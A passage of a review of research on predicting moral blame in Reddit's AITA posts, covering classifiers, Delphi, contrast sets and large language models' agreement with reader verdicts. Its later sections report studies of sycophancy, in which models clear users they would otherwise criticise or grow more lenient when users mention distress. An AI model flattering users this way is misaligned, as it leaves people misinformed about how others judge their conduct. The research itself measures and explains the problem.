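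Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a post, so the researcher would have to split long posts. The researcher would also have to show that the score predicts verdicts better than a trivial feature such as post length.

### Agents, victims and grammar

Dyadic morality predicts that people blame whoever acts, not whoever suffers. Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, looked for this pattern in the grammar of 22,795 AITA posts from November 2018 to April 2019, all with a YTA or NTA verdict. Their software labelled the agent (who acts) and the patient (who is affected) in each sentence. In "He called me names", "he" is the agent and "me" is the patient.

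The pattern was present but tiny. Narrators made up 50.2% of the agents in YTA posts and 48.2% in NTA posts. They made up 23.2% of the patients in YTA posts and 23.8% in NTA posts. Because the posts contain roughly 800,000 agents, even a two-point gap is statistically significant, but it is almost no help in predicting the verdict on any one post.

The passive voice made more difference. The narrator was the subject of 37.4% of the passives in YTA posts and 45.8% in NTA posts. Zhou and colleagues had predicted more first-person passives in YTA posts, because laboratory studies had found that a victim seems more responsible as the subject of a passive sentence ("X was threatened by Y"). Nguyen and colleagues cited Zhou and colleagues' result in their study of AITA topics.

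Zhou and colleagues conclude that the way narrators describe a situation appears to influence blame. Their data can't establish that, since the events themselves may explain both the wording and the verdict. As the researchers acknowledge, narrators who feel guilty may also write differently, so readers could be responding to the narrators' self-blame.

Grammatical agency is also a poor substitute for moral agency. One of the paper's examples of a first-person agent is a narrator who doesn't want a fiancé to keep looking after freeloaders. In that sentence, the narrator only objects to what someone else is doing. Mara is the grammatical agent of "I shut the door" whether she shut it on purpose or by accident.

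*The blame game*, by Ruijie Xi and Munindar Singh, applies many more measures to 32,696 posts from July 2020 to July 2021. For each post, the researchers separated the words describing the narrator from those describing other people, then used published word lists to score each set on measures including power, emotion, care and harm. They used a regression to calculate an odds ratio for each measure, which is the factor by which the odds of a YTA verdict change when the measure rises by one unit. A ratio of 1 means no association.

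The odds ratios for harm words are probably the closest published test of whether a harm score predicts verdicts. They were 0.97 for harm words describing the narrator and 1.00 for those describing the other party, and neither was statistically significant. This suggests that the amount of harm vocabulary in a story does very little to help predict who readers will blame. However, counting harm words is much cruder than asking a language model to rate harm, so the result doesn't show how well a model's ratings would predict verdicts.

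Grammatical roles had odds ratios further from 1 in this study, 1.93 for the narrator as agent and 0.53 for the narrator as patient. But these measures are proportions, so each ratio compares a narrator who is always in that role with one who never is. The two-percentage-point difference that Zhou and colleagues found would raise the odds of blame by just over 1%.

The results for emotional vocabulary are confusing. Posts with a negative tone had an odds ratio of 3.18, which might seem to support using a toxicity score. But the ratio was also above 1 for posts with a positive tone (1.18) and for the numerical sentiment score (1.78), which rises as a post becomes more positive. Xi and Singh suggest that extreme sentiment triggers blame. It is at least as likely that the separate ratios are impossible to interpret because the regression includes several overlapping measures of tone.

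Both pairs of results come with a prediction test, in which a program has to choose between YTA and NTA. The scores are macro-F1.

| Basis of the prediction | Posts from 2018–19 | Posts from 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering NTA | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Tossing a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Length | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Length with agent and patient counts | 0.56 | – |
| Frequencies of words and two-word phrases | 0.62 | – |
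| Word frequencies, topics and psychological word lists | – | 0.65 |
| BERT, a language model from 2018 | – | 0.72 |

Always answering NTA would be right about 60% of the time in both collections, but its macro-F1 would be low. A coin toss is a harder baseline to beat on macro-F1, and Zhou and colleagues' grammatical counts barely beat it, with a score of 0.56. Most of that score comes from length, since NTA posts averaged 384 words and punctuation marks and YTA posts 333. Adding the counts of agents and patients raised the score by 0.01, and adding the passives didn't raise it. A toxicity score that reached 0.55 on these posts would predict verdicts no better than a word count.

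The second column needs more caution because its scores would probably be lower on the forum as a whole. Xi and Singh kept only posts with at least 50 direct replies whose most common verdict matched the official one, which excludes many of the closely divided posts.

Some of the reported figures also conflict. F1 can't be higher than the average of precision (the share of a program's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the cases it finds). The paper gives BERT a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.69, so its F1 can't exceed 0.67, but the reported F1 is higher. At least one of the three figures must be wrong. The paper also reports that the score falls from 0.65 to 0.49, no better than chance, without the psychological word lists. Yet the program still had word frequencies, and Zhou and colleagues reached 0.62 with those alone. The conclusion that vocabulary predicts verdicts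 somewhat better than chance is safer than the ranking of the features.

### The sentences that readers quote

Some AITA commenters quote the sentence from a post that decided the matter for them. Xi and Singh (2023), in *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives*, call such a sentence a moral spark. They collected posts that commenters had quoted from and split them into 483,583 sentences, about 20% of which had been quoted. They then examined which kinds of sentence commenters tend to quote and which are associated with blame.

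Sentences with a higher share of swearwords were more likely to be quoted, with an odds ratio of 4.19. Because the measure is again a proportion of the sentence's words, one swearword in a sentence of ten words would raise the odds of quotation by about 15%. Sentences with words for anger and disgust were also more likely to be quoted, while those with details such as times were less likely.

Commenters often quoted sentences in which someone gets bullied, but they tended not to blame the victim. Sentences in which someone is mean to another person were associated with blame. A toxicity classifier may well respond to many of the words that catch a reader's eye, but it cannot predict whether the reader will condemn the person in the sentence or feel sorry for them.

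Sentences that the software matched to "PersonX cannot help PersonY" were also associated with blame, even though someone who was unable to help has an excuse in Malle and colleagues' path model. This may be because people write "I can't help you" when they mean they won't, and the software doesn't distinguish refusal from real inability.

The published version of *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives* covers 24,676 posts and 175,988 comments. It reports that adding sparks, the sentences commenters quote from a post, to pretrained language models improved their verdict predictions by up to 5.5% in F1. This is good evidence that the quoted sentences carry information about the verdict. Sparks are less useful for judging a new post, because commenters choose them while explaining their verdicts. Before anyone has commented, a program would have to guess which sentences they will quote.

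### Moral themes

Another approach sorts text by moral theme. Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral intuitions fall into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Researchers used to detect these with dictionaries that assign words to foundations. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) list the problems with this method in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*. A single use of "refuse" in a 140-word post was enough to mark the post as being about authority. One dictionary associates "father" with authority and "mother" with care. Two of the dictionaries share only 281 words, less than half of the smaller one.

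Nguyen and colleagues replaced the dictionaries with Mformer, five neural classifiers trained on 87,135 human-labelled tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. Each classifier scores a text from 0 to 1 for one moral foundation. On held-out examples from the same sources, the classifiers' AUCs were between 0.83 and 0.85, well above those of the dictionaries. On two large outside collections of short moral rules, the AUCs fell to between 0.65 and 0.80, which the researchers attribute largely to unreliable labels in those collections.

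The choice of tool changed the findings about AITA. The group's 2022 study used a dictionary on posts about family and marriage and found every foundation except fairness prominent. With Mformer, only loyalty was prominent. But the two methods showed consistent patterns when *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used both to analyse language models' explanations of their choices.

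Neither tool identifies who is at fault. Mformer is suitable for finding themes but not for judging anyone, because it does not distinguish between upholding a moral foundation and violating it. A story about nursing a sick friend and a story about tormenting one can both score high on care. Nguyen and colleagues designed it this way on purpose, partly because cultures differ on which traits count as virtues.

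The themes can still show how the two sides of an argument differ. Nguyen and colleagues scored all 466,485 judgements in 2,135 AITA threads where readers had split fairly evenly. In one thread, a man had invited his atheist friends to his wedding party but not to the long Catholic ceremony. 397 readers thought he was not in the wrong and 471 thought he was. Judgements in his favour had 1.57 times the odds of appealing to care, since he was trying to spare his friends. Those against him appealed more to fairness, authority and sanctity, and the two sides did not clearly differ in their appeals to loyalty.

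At least one foundation was associated with one side in 53.2% of the threads. If the researchers tested each of the five foundations at the usual 5% level without a correction, chance would produce such an association in about 23% of threads. So the themes differ between the sides, but less often than the 53.2% suggests. The themes also come from the comments, where readers justify a verdict they have already reached. Knowing that a post raises questions of fairness would not show which side had been unfair.

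### Predicting a verdict and detecting one

The remaining systems learned from moral labels directly. The programs that came with Scruples, Lourie and colleagues' collection of AITA stories, used a story's title and original text to predict how readers had voted across all five verdicts. They did much worse than humans, but their scores are hard to compare with later ones because most later studies simplified the labels. *The blame game* and Zhou and colleagues dropped ESH and NAH posts. In their studies of commenters, Hou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues instead counted ESH with YTA and NAH with NTA. Either approach leaves two possible answers instead of five.

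Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022), in *‘Am I the Bad One’?*, report much better predictions. They collected about 175,000 posts from January 2020 to December 2021, labelled each with its official verdict, and merged YTA and ESH into a single at-fault label. They then trained several models related to BERT to predict the label from the post. RoBERTa reached an accuracy of 87%, and Longformer, which accepts longer texts, did about as well.

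Whether 87% accuracy is good depends on how often a program would be right by always guessing the more common label. RoBERTa's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a program that always gives the same answer and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.76. A classifier with 87% accuracy can reach 0.76 only if the more common label covers no more than about 72% of the test posts. Always guessing that label would therefore have been right at most about 72% of the time, so RoBERTa's accuracy was at least about 15 percentage points higher.

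That improvement is large, possibly too large. It far exceeds what BERT achieved in *The blame game*, even though Xi and Singh had selected posts with clearer verdicts. A bigger training set and a better model could explain some of the difference. Alhassan and colleagues also removed posts with low scores to make sure that each post had received some attention, which could explain some of it too.

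Another possible explanation for the 87% result is that some posts gave away the verdict in a later edit, such as "Edit: you're right, I'll apologise to her". Scruples avoided this by using the original texts. Alhassan and colleagues downloaded the posts later through Reddit's interface, which returns the current version, and the cleaning steps they list don't include removing edits. The effect might be small, but someone would need to repeat the test on the original texts before treating 87% as a measure of how well a program can judge a story.

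Unlike these classifiers, the one in *Analysis of Moral Judgment on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2022) takes a reader's comment as input, not the narrator's post. It detects whether the commenter thinks the narrator was in the wrong. The researchers used the code at the start of each comment as the label. The earlier version of the paper, *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, gives results for 1,260,818 comments on 7,500 posts. The best model, Judge-BERT, had an accuracy of 89.03%, compared with 64.2% for always guessing that the commenter sided with the narrator.

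Detecting a verdict in a comment is much easier than predicting one from the post, because a comment usually states its author's opinion explicitly. The word most typical of comments against the narrator was "you", and "petty" also ranked high. If a reader tells Mara, "You checked the frame, and nobody could have known he'd reach back", the reader has already weighed foresight and care. A program needs only to recognise that this clears her, whereas with the post alone it would have to assess foresight and care itself.

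Some simpler methods did poorly even on the easier task. Doc2Vec, for example, was right 65.92% of the time, slightly better than always guessing the more common verdict, but it found only 13.5% of the comments that blamed the narrator.

Botzer and colleagues used Judge-BERT to label the top-rated comments on ten other Reddit forums, most of which don't use AITA's codes. This is a sensible use, because detecting verdicts in comments lets researchers study how people blame one another wherever they argue in writing. But it isn't evidence that a program can work out who deserves blame from a description of what happened.

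### Delphi and its critics

The best-known attempt to build a program that judges conduct is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. It was more ambitious than a predictor of AITA verdicts because a user could briefly describe almost any act and receive a judgement such as "it's good" or "you should". It also gave yes-or-no answers to moral claims and chose the better of two acts. According to Alhassan and colleagues, its developers trained it on about 1.7 million examples with moral labels from crowdworkers.

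*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, describes several ways of scoring its answers. For open questions, the researchers sorted answers into good, discretionary (neither good nor bad) and bad. They also calculated a more lenient score that merged good and discretionary, so calling a praiseworthy act merely acceptable counted as correct. For a sample of 1,000 examples, they paid crowdworkers to say whether Delphi's wording was a plausible judgement. This test is also lenient, because people can find an answer plausible even if they would have answered differently.

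Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, gives Delphi's reported accuracy as 93% on average and 98.1% on yes-or-no questions, the latter 4.3% higher than human annotators. He doesn't give the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, so it is unclear how close to 98.1% such a guess would come. A program can predict human judgements better than a person can because each annotator has personal opinions that differ from the group's, while a program that has learned from many people's labels can reproduce the usual answer.

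Critics mainly targeted that same strength. As Fitzgerald recounts, Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi's developers treated ethics as a fixed set of benchmarks, although people continually revise their norms by arguing about them. At best, such a model captures what one group thought at one time. Yet Delphi's answers were phrased as instructions. "You should do your homework" sounds like a moral truth, while an accurate answer would be that these annotators think doing homework is good. *The blame game* cites a related objection that training on crowd labels without any underlying moral framework is deeply flawed.

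Delphi's developers have defended it as a description of what people think, not a source of moral advice. This is a reasonable defence of the research, since predicting common opinion is a legitimate aim. It is less convincing as a defence of how Delphi phrases its answers, because a user who reads "you should" has no reason to take it as a survey result. Alhassan and colleagues were more careful. They claim only to predict what users of one forum will decide, and they warn against drawing conclusions about the moral abilities of language models in general.

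Critics also objected that Delphi applied general rules too readily. One added fact can defeat a rule of thumb such as "it's wrong to hurt your brother". Short descriptions often leave out such facts, but Delphi answered anyway. Some of its developers, including Liwei Jiang, the first author of the original paper, later worked on ClarifyDelphi, a system that asks for missing context before a judgement. If Mara typed "shutting a door on my brother's hand", a good question would be whether she knew his hand was there.

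ClarifyDelphi addresses this problem better than higher accuracy would, because it asks the user questions. Even a very accurate classifier can't recover a fact that the user left out of a short description. But asking the right question helps only if the program then changes its judgement in response to the answer.

### Changing a few words

A contrast set tests whether a model has learned what makes conduct wrong. A researcher takes examples that the model labels correctly and changes each one slightly, usually in a way that reverses the correct label. If the model has learned this, its answer should change when the correct label does.

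Fitzgerald did this with Moral Stories, a collection of short accounts, written by crowdworkers, of someone following or breaking a social norm. The input includes the situation, the person's intention, what they did and what happened next, and the label marks the action as moral or not. The collection's creators had found that a classifier scored 84% with the action alone, and 99% when it also had the norm, the context and the consequences. Fitzgerald used a version of RoBERTa that was 99.55% accurate on the original test. He then edited the stories in several ways.

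| Edit | Stories | Right label reversed? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | – | 99.55% |
| Names or genders swapped | 324 | No | 100% |
| An irrelevant or misleading norm attached | 333 | No | 98.20% |
| Wording that openly calls the act moral or immoral | 227 | No | 77.09% |
| Wording that hints at a judgement | 101 | No | 59.41% |
| Facts of the story changed | 188 | Yes | 51.58% |

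Some of the changes of fact involved only three to five words. In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, which Fitzgerald changed to candy cigarettes. This made the gift harmless but left almost everything else in the text the same. The model did worst on changes to an object, labelling only 26% of them correctly, though there were only 23.

RoBERTa's accuracy of 51.58% means that it changed its answer in about half of the edited stories. The edits reversed the correct label, so a model that ignored them and repeated its original answers would have scored close to zero, which is a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing. RoBERTa responded to the facts some of the time, but far less reliably than the earlier accuracy of 99.55% would suggest.

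The model also had the opposite fault of changing answers that it should have kept when edits left the facts unchanged. Some edits introduced open bias by adding a wrong verdict, such as Fitzgerald's example that Sam "behaves morally" by shooting a man who took his parking space. These lowered accuracy by more than 22 points. Subtler hints lowered it more, but some of those errors may be excusable. Throwing away clothes "that could have gone to impoverished children" is arguably worse than throwing away children's clothes, and Fitzgerald accepts that people might label some of the reworded stories differently. Narrators on AITA have good reason to present their own conduct as justified, and a classifier with this weakness would favour those who did so most skilfully.

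The study is small, and Fitzgerald wrote the edits and decided the new labels himself, mostly without other raters. With 188 stories, sampling error could shift the 51.58% result by about seven points in either direction. The study tested one model, from a generation that large language models have since surpassed. But the 48-point drop is much too large for sampling error to explain, and a few disputed labels would not remove it.

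The factual changes were to settings, behaviour, occupations, objects and small points of wording. Fitzgerald did not separately test changes to what a person intended or could have foreseen. A contrast set for blame would need to include such changes. For example, it could change "after checking the frame" to "after seeing his hand" in Mara's story and leave the broken fingers unchanged.

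## How closely do large language models agree with human verdicts?

A large language model can read a dilemma and return a verdict with reasons, without any training on AITA's labels. These models write fluently about intentions, duties and excuses, so one might expect them to match readers' verdicts better than the classifiers did.

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) tested seven models on 10,826 AITA posts from October 2022 to March 2023, which as far as they knew was after the models' training data ended. Each model received the full post and the forum's definitions of the five verdicts, then chose a verdict and explained it in a paragraph. The models judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged each post twice because it cost more.

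The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. Reddit's verdict is the one in the top comment.

| | NTA verdicts | YTA verdicts | Agreement with Reddit | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 76.4% | 17.0% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
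| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 79.2% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 agreed most closely with Reddit's verdicts, but its alpha of 0.34 is low. Claude Haiku was the most consistent model, yet it agreed with Reddit only slightly more than chance would produce, so a model's consistency doesn't indicate that it agrees with human verdicts. The models didn't agree much with one another either, with a highest alpha of 0.33 between any two.

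In one post, a woman refuses to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The seven models gave four different verdicts. Most of them weighed the sister's need for support against the value of facing her fears. The top Reddit comment blamed the narrator, reasoning that a lesson in confidence might be fine over a coffee order but not when her sister risked a pregnancy.

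The models did better as a group. When more of them answered NTA or YTA, a larger share of Reddit's commenters had usually given the same verdict. Repeated runs of a single large model showed a similar pattern. Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that an ensemble can reproduce the forum's consensus, but their evidence is a rise in average shares across thousands of posts, and the ensemble could still be wrong about many individual posts.

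Newer models have long since replaced all seven, so the scores don't show what current models can do, but the measurement problems remain.

### How a lenient model can score well

These results would have looked much better if reported as accuracy instead of alpha. The alphas and verdict shares imply that Claude Haiku and GPT-4 each matched Reddit's verdict on 73% to 74% of the posts, but always answering NTA ("not the asshole") would have matched 76.4%.

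The same calculation explains why GPT-4's alpha is twice Haiku's. Haiku and Reddit both answered NTA so often that they would agree on about 68% of posts by chance. For GPT-4 and Reddit the figure is about 60%, so the same accuracy reflects more agreement beyond chance.

An invented example shows how much an accuracy score can hide. Suppose readers blamed 200 narrators and cleared 800, and three programs judge the same posts. Kappa can be read the same way as alpha.

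| | Always "not at fault" | Lenient model | Even-handed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed narrators it finds (of 200) | 0 | 20 | 150 |
| Cleared narrators it clears (of 800) | 800 | 790 | 660 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy if readers had blamed half the narrators | 50% | 54% | 79% |

The lenient and the even-handed model have the same accuracy, but the lenient one misses nine out of ten narrators readers blamed. An employer who used it to screen complaints would hardly ever find anyone at fault. Researchers therefore need to report the two kinds of error separately, or at least use a measure that corrects for chance.

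### When readers are divided

A single verdict also hides how many readers disagreed with it. Russo and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests on the Moral Dilemma Dataset, described earlier. They asked each of ten models to judge every dilemma as many times as people had, 32 on average, and compared how often people and models judged the narrator's conduct acceptable. If people did so 60% of the time and a model 90%, the gap is 0.30.

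The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of 0.25. The Claude models averaged 0.28. A "council" that pooled answers from all the models had the smallest average gap, 0.22.

The gaps were small when at least nine in ten people agreed. They grew as consensus fell, reaching about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the council where people split almost evenly. At an even split, a gap of 0.34 is equivalent to a model dividing its answers 84 to 16. Chance variation among 32 answers could explain at most about 0.10 of that gap. Even the best models often gave nearly the same answer every time to questions that divided people.

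This matters less for predicting the majority verdict than for estimating how many people disagree with it. If 55% of readers would clear Mara, a model that always clears her predicts the majority correctly. But she would be badly mistaken if she concluded from its consistent answers that hardly anyone would blame her.

Pooling models' answers helps partly because, when the models disagree, their combined answers fall between the extremes, which is closer to an evenly divided public than one model's near-unanimous answers are. This can happen even if the models disagree for different reasons than people do.

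Russo and colleagues also tried telling the models to answer as forum members of particular ages and genders, sampled to match the commenters. This did no better than asking the Claude models directly, so differences in age and gender probably don't explain much of the gap. Giving the models moral values sampled from people's explanations of their verdicts on similar topics worked better, improving alignment by 64.3%, but this method requires a collection of human explanations.

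### Leniency towards the narrator

In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) used a more balanced set of posts, which makes a lenient model easier to spot. They took 847 top-rated AITA posts, excluding contested cases, and asked five models whether the narrator was at fault. The table shows how often each model agreed with the forum.

| Model | 454 posts where readers blamed the narrator | 393 posts where they did not |
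|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.2% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 68.5% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.9% | 84.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 50.9% | 89.3% |

Four of the five models were clearly lenient. Excluding ties, the models' majority vote cleared 36.0% of the narrators whom readers had blamed, but blamed only 9.9% of those whom readers had cleared.

The share of narrators whom readers blamed can change which model has the highest overall accuracy. On these 847 posts, Gemini's accuracy is about 74% and o4-mini's about 69%. If readers had blamed only 22% of narrators, as in Betti and colleagues' collection, the same rates of agreement on blamed and unblamed narrators would give Gemini about 75% and o4-mini about 81%. o4-mini would score higher despite missing nearly half of the narrators whom readers blamed.

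Li, Kang and De Bie then translated the posts into Chinese. On posts where readers had blamed the narrator, the rates at which DeepSeek and Qwen blamed the narrator fell by more than 20%, while Claude's verdicts were stable. This is worrying for anyone who expects a model to judge the same way in every language, but the cause is unclear. DeepSeek had produced all the translations, as Li, Kang and De Bie acknowledge, and it may have softened the wording. The forum's verdicts also came from people who read the posts in English, so they can't show how Chinese readers would have judged the translations.

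The models' leniency may come from sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and most people like to hear that they were right. The narrators' one-sided accounts are a less likely explanation, because AITA's readers saw the same accounts and blamed the narrators anyway.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the narrator. On average, the models classified the narrator as not at fault in 51% of them.

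The same paper gives good evidence that developers have an incentive to build agreeable models. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. On a seven-point scale, those who got the sycophantic version came away about one point surer that they had been right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

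The 51% is harder to interpret. Readers had blamed the narrator in every post in the test, so any disagreement with them counts as siding with the user. A model that chose between the two verdicts at random would score 50%. The test shows that the models cleared many people whom the forum condemned, but not that they did so to please the user. To find that out, researchers have to check whether a model's verdict changes when the person it is judging is no longer the user.

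### Deference or a different standard?

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, made that comparison with newer models on the same kind of posts. They gave each model the story once in the user's own voice and once as a neutral third-person account, and another model judged which answer assigned more fault. Each post scores 1 if the third-person answer assigned more fault, 0 if it assigned less, and ½ if the two assigned the same. The deference score is the average across posts.

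Suppose a model is harsher in the third person on 10 of 100 posts, more lenient on 4, and unchanged on 86. Its score is (10 + 0 + 43)/100, or 0.53. A score of 0.5 means no net shift towards the user.

GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all from 2026, scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model from 2025, scored 0.56. By this measure, the three newer models did not favour the narrator for being the user.

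The models still often disagreed with the forum. Isley and colleagues' sample sizes imply that GPT-5.6 Terra blamed the narrator in about 50% of the posts where the top comment had done so, Claude Sonnet 5 in 46%, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 52% and Llama 4 Scout in 18%. The answers were open-ended, so the rest include mixed or non-committal replies as well as ones that cleared the narrator. The most likely explanation for the three newer models is that they apply a gentler standard to everybody or avoid giving verdicts, rather than defer to the user.

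A model that judges more gently than the top Reddit comment is not necessarily mistaken. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, 200 people judged posts where both the top comment and a model had blamed the narrator. They judged the narrator not to be in the wrong 27% of the time. A single Reddit comment is an unreliable standard, and many people would agree with some of the model verdicts counted as errors.

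The paper's main argument is that researchers often mistake good manners for sycophancy. Some measures count an answer as more sycophantic if it validates the user's feelings or sounds positive. But people also do these things when they disagree constructively, a style psychologists call conversational receptiveness. For example, "I can see why you were hurt, but you were wrong to read her messages" acknowledges the user's feelings without changing the verdict.

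To test this, Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite Reddit's comments in a more receptive style. The rewrites kept the same verdict in 97.9% of cases, but their sycophancy scores rose sharply. Participants preferred the rewritten human comments by 1.50 points on a seven-point quality scale, and the preference held among those who thought the narrator was in the wrong. The gain from rewriting model answers, which were already more receptive, was only 0.13 points.

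However, it is hard to change a model's manner without also changing its verdict. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When each model first wrote its judgement and then revised only the style, the scores rose only to 0.48 and 0.50. A developer who wants a kind answer and an independent verdict should therefore have the model write its judgement before revising the style.

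Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found much more deference in seven mostly older models. They first asked each model, in five different wordings, to evaluate the narrator of a post as a third party, and took the majority verdict. They then sent the same text as a user's message, with no instruction to evaluate it. Across 200 AITA posts, between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of a model's critical verdicts disappeared when it answered the user directly. Changes in the other direction were rare.

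One narrator had served on a jury, recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model asked to evaluate the narrator's conduct called it highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the same story came from the user, the model said disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

The two studies tested different models, so newer ones may simply be better. But Li, Menon and colleagues also changed both whether the narrator was the user and whether anyone had asked for an evaluation. An instruction to evaluate someone's actions invites criticism, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fault with 94% of the narrators when given such an instruction. Some of the missing criticism may therefore be due to the missing instruction. They also used only two labels for these posts, so a reply that avoided judging the user counted as finding the user not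 at fault.

Their second experiment is better controlled, because it changed only what the model knew about the user's mood. Before the post, the model learned that the user had recently been feeling lonely, distressed, sad, angry, happy, content or optimistic. On average, loneliness raised the share of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was between 17 and 25 points, depending on the mood. Claude changed little when the information came from a background note, but its share rose by 16 points when users said themselves that they were distressed.

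A person's state of mind during an act can excuse it. These notes, however, described only a recent mood without connecting it to the conduct, and even a happy mood made the models more lenient. A model can reasonably speak gently to a lonely person, but clearing them of something it would otherwise criticise leaves them worse informed about how others see their conduct.

### When the verdict changes but the facts do not

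Isley and colleagues' deference score can be 0.5 even if a model changes its verdict on many posts, because shifts towards and away from the user cancel out. Counting every change gives a different measure of how reliable the verdicts are.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did this with 2,939 posts from early 2025 and four models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways. Some edits were trivial, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Others changed the narration, either by removing AITA's jargon or by retelling the story in the third person about "the main person". A third group added a short persuasive remark. In a check of 100 rewrites, two reviewers agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

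The researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict on some posts, without altering the posts themselves. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message (the developer's standing instructions), or sent the post with no instructions. The table shows how often the verdict changed. The row for repeat runs gives the share of unaltered posts on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict.

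| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Trivial edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Changed narration | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Persuasive remark | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions moved | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% |

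van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the trivial edits as harmless, because on average they changed no more verdicts than rerunning the model did. That is fair for DeepSeek and Qwen. For GPT-4.1, a remark about the weather or a similar edit changed nearly twice as many verdicts as the repeat runs.

Changes of narration had a much larger effect, and retelling in the third person had the largest, at 27.3%. A retelling may make the narrator seem more distant, or leave the reader less sure what he intended, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva grant that such things can be morally relevant. They also compared the models only with themselves. Human readers might change some of their verdicts too if they saw the rewritten posts, so the 27.3% is not purely a rate of error. It is still too high for anyone who wants a model to give the same verdict when two people describe the same event.

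Across all 11 kinds of rewriting, 58% of the verdicts that changed went from blaming the narrator, alone or with others, to clearing him, or the reverse.

The persuasive remarks sometimes backfired. In one case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. The rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three then blamed him. Over the whole collection, remarks of this kind increased verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points, while a remark that other people had criticised the narrator increased them by 4.3.

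These shifts count against the idea that models simply agree with whatever a user claims, but giving weight to other people's unexplained opinions is no better. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) found that nine models yielded to such opinions on short moral questions about equally often whether or not the opinions supported the benchmark's answer. However, the models' accuracy without any pressure was close to chance.

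The rates for changes of format look highest, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than content, but the comparison isn't quite fair. They measured the rewrites on the full collection, where more than half the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those verdicts were the most stable. For the format tests, they drew equal numbers of the four main verdicts, which gives the less stable ones more weight. Each format figure also rests on only 100 unaltered posts per model, so chance could shift it by up to about ten points.

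The result for posts without instructions warrants caution because another model had to convert free-form advice into one of the five verdicts. Two people who tried the same task on a sample agreed on the verdict only 66% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on whether the advice implied that the narrator was at fault, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact rates.

That pattern helps explain the models' leniency. Across all 1,200 texts in the format tests, including rewritten ones, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict first, but in only 9.2% when they had no instructions. About a fifth of the replies to unaltered posts without instructions gave no verdict. Mara could get a firm YTA from a model that an app developer had told to pick a label, and sympathetic advice from the same model in an ordinary chat.

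Models that write out their reasoning before answering were not much more consistent. Four of them changed between 17.2% (o3-mini) and 22.9% (QwQ-32B) of their verdicts on the same 1,200 texts. Asking a model several times is a practical precaution, because rewording was most likely to change its verdict on posts where it also gave different verdicts across identical runs. Disagreement between runs can therefore be a sign that the case is close.

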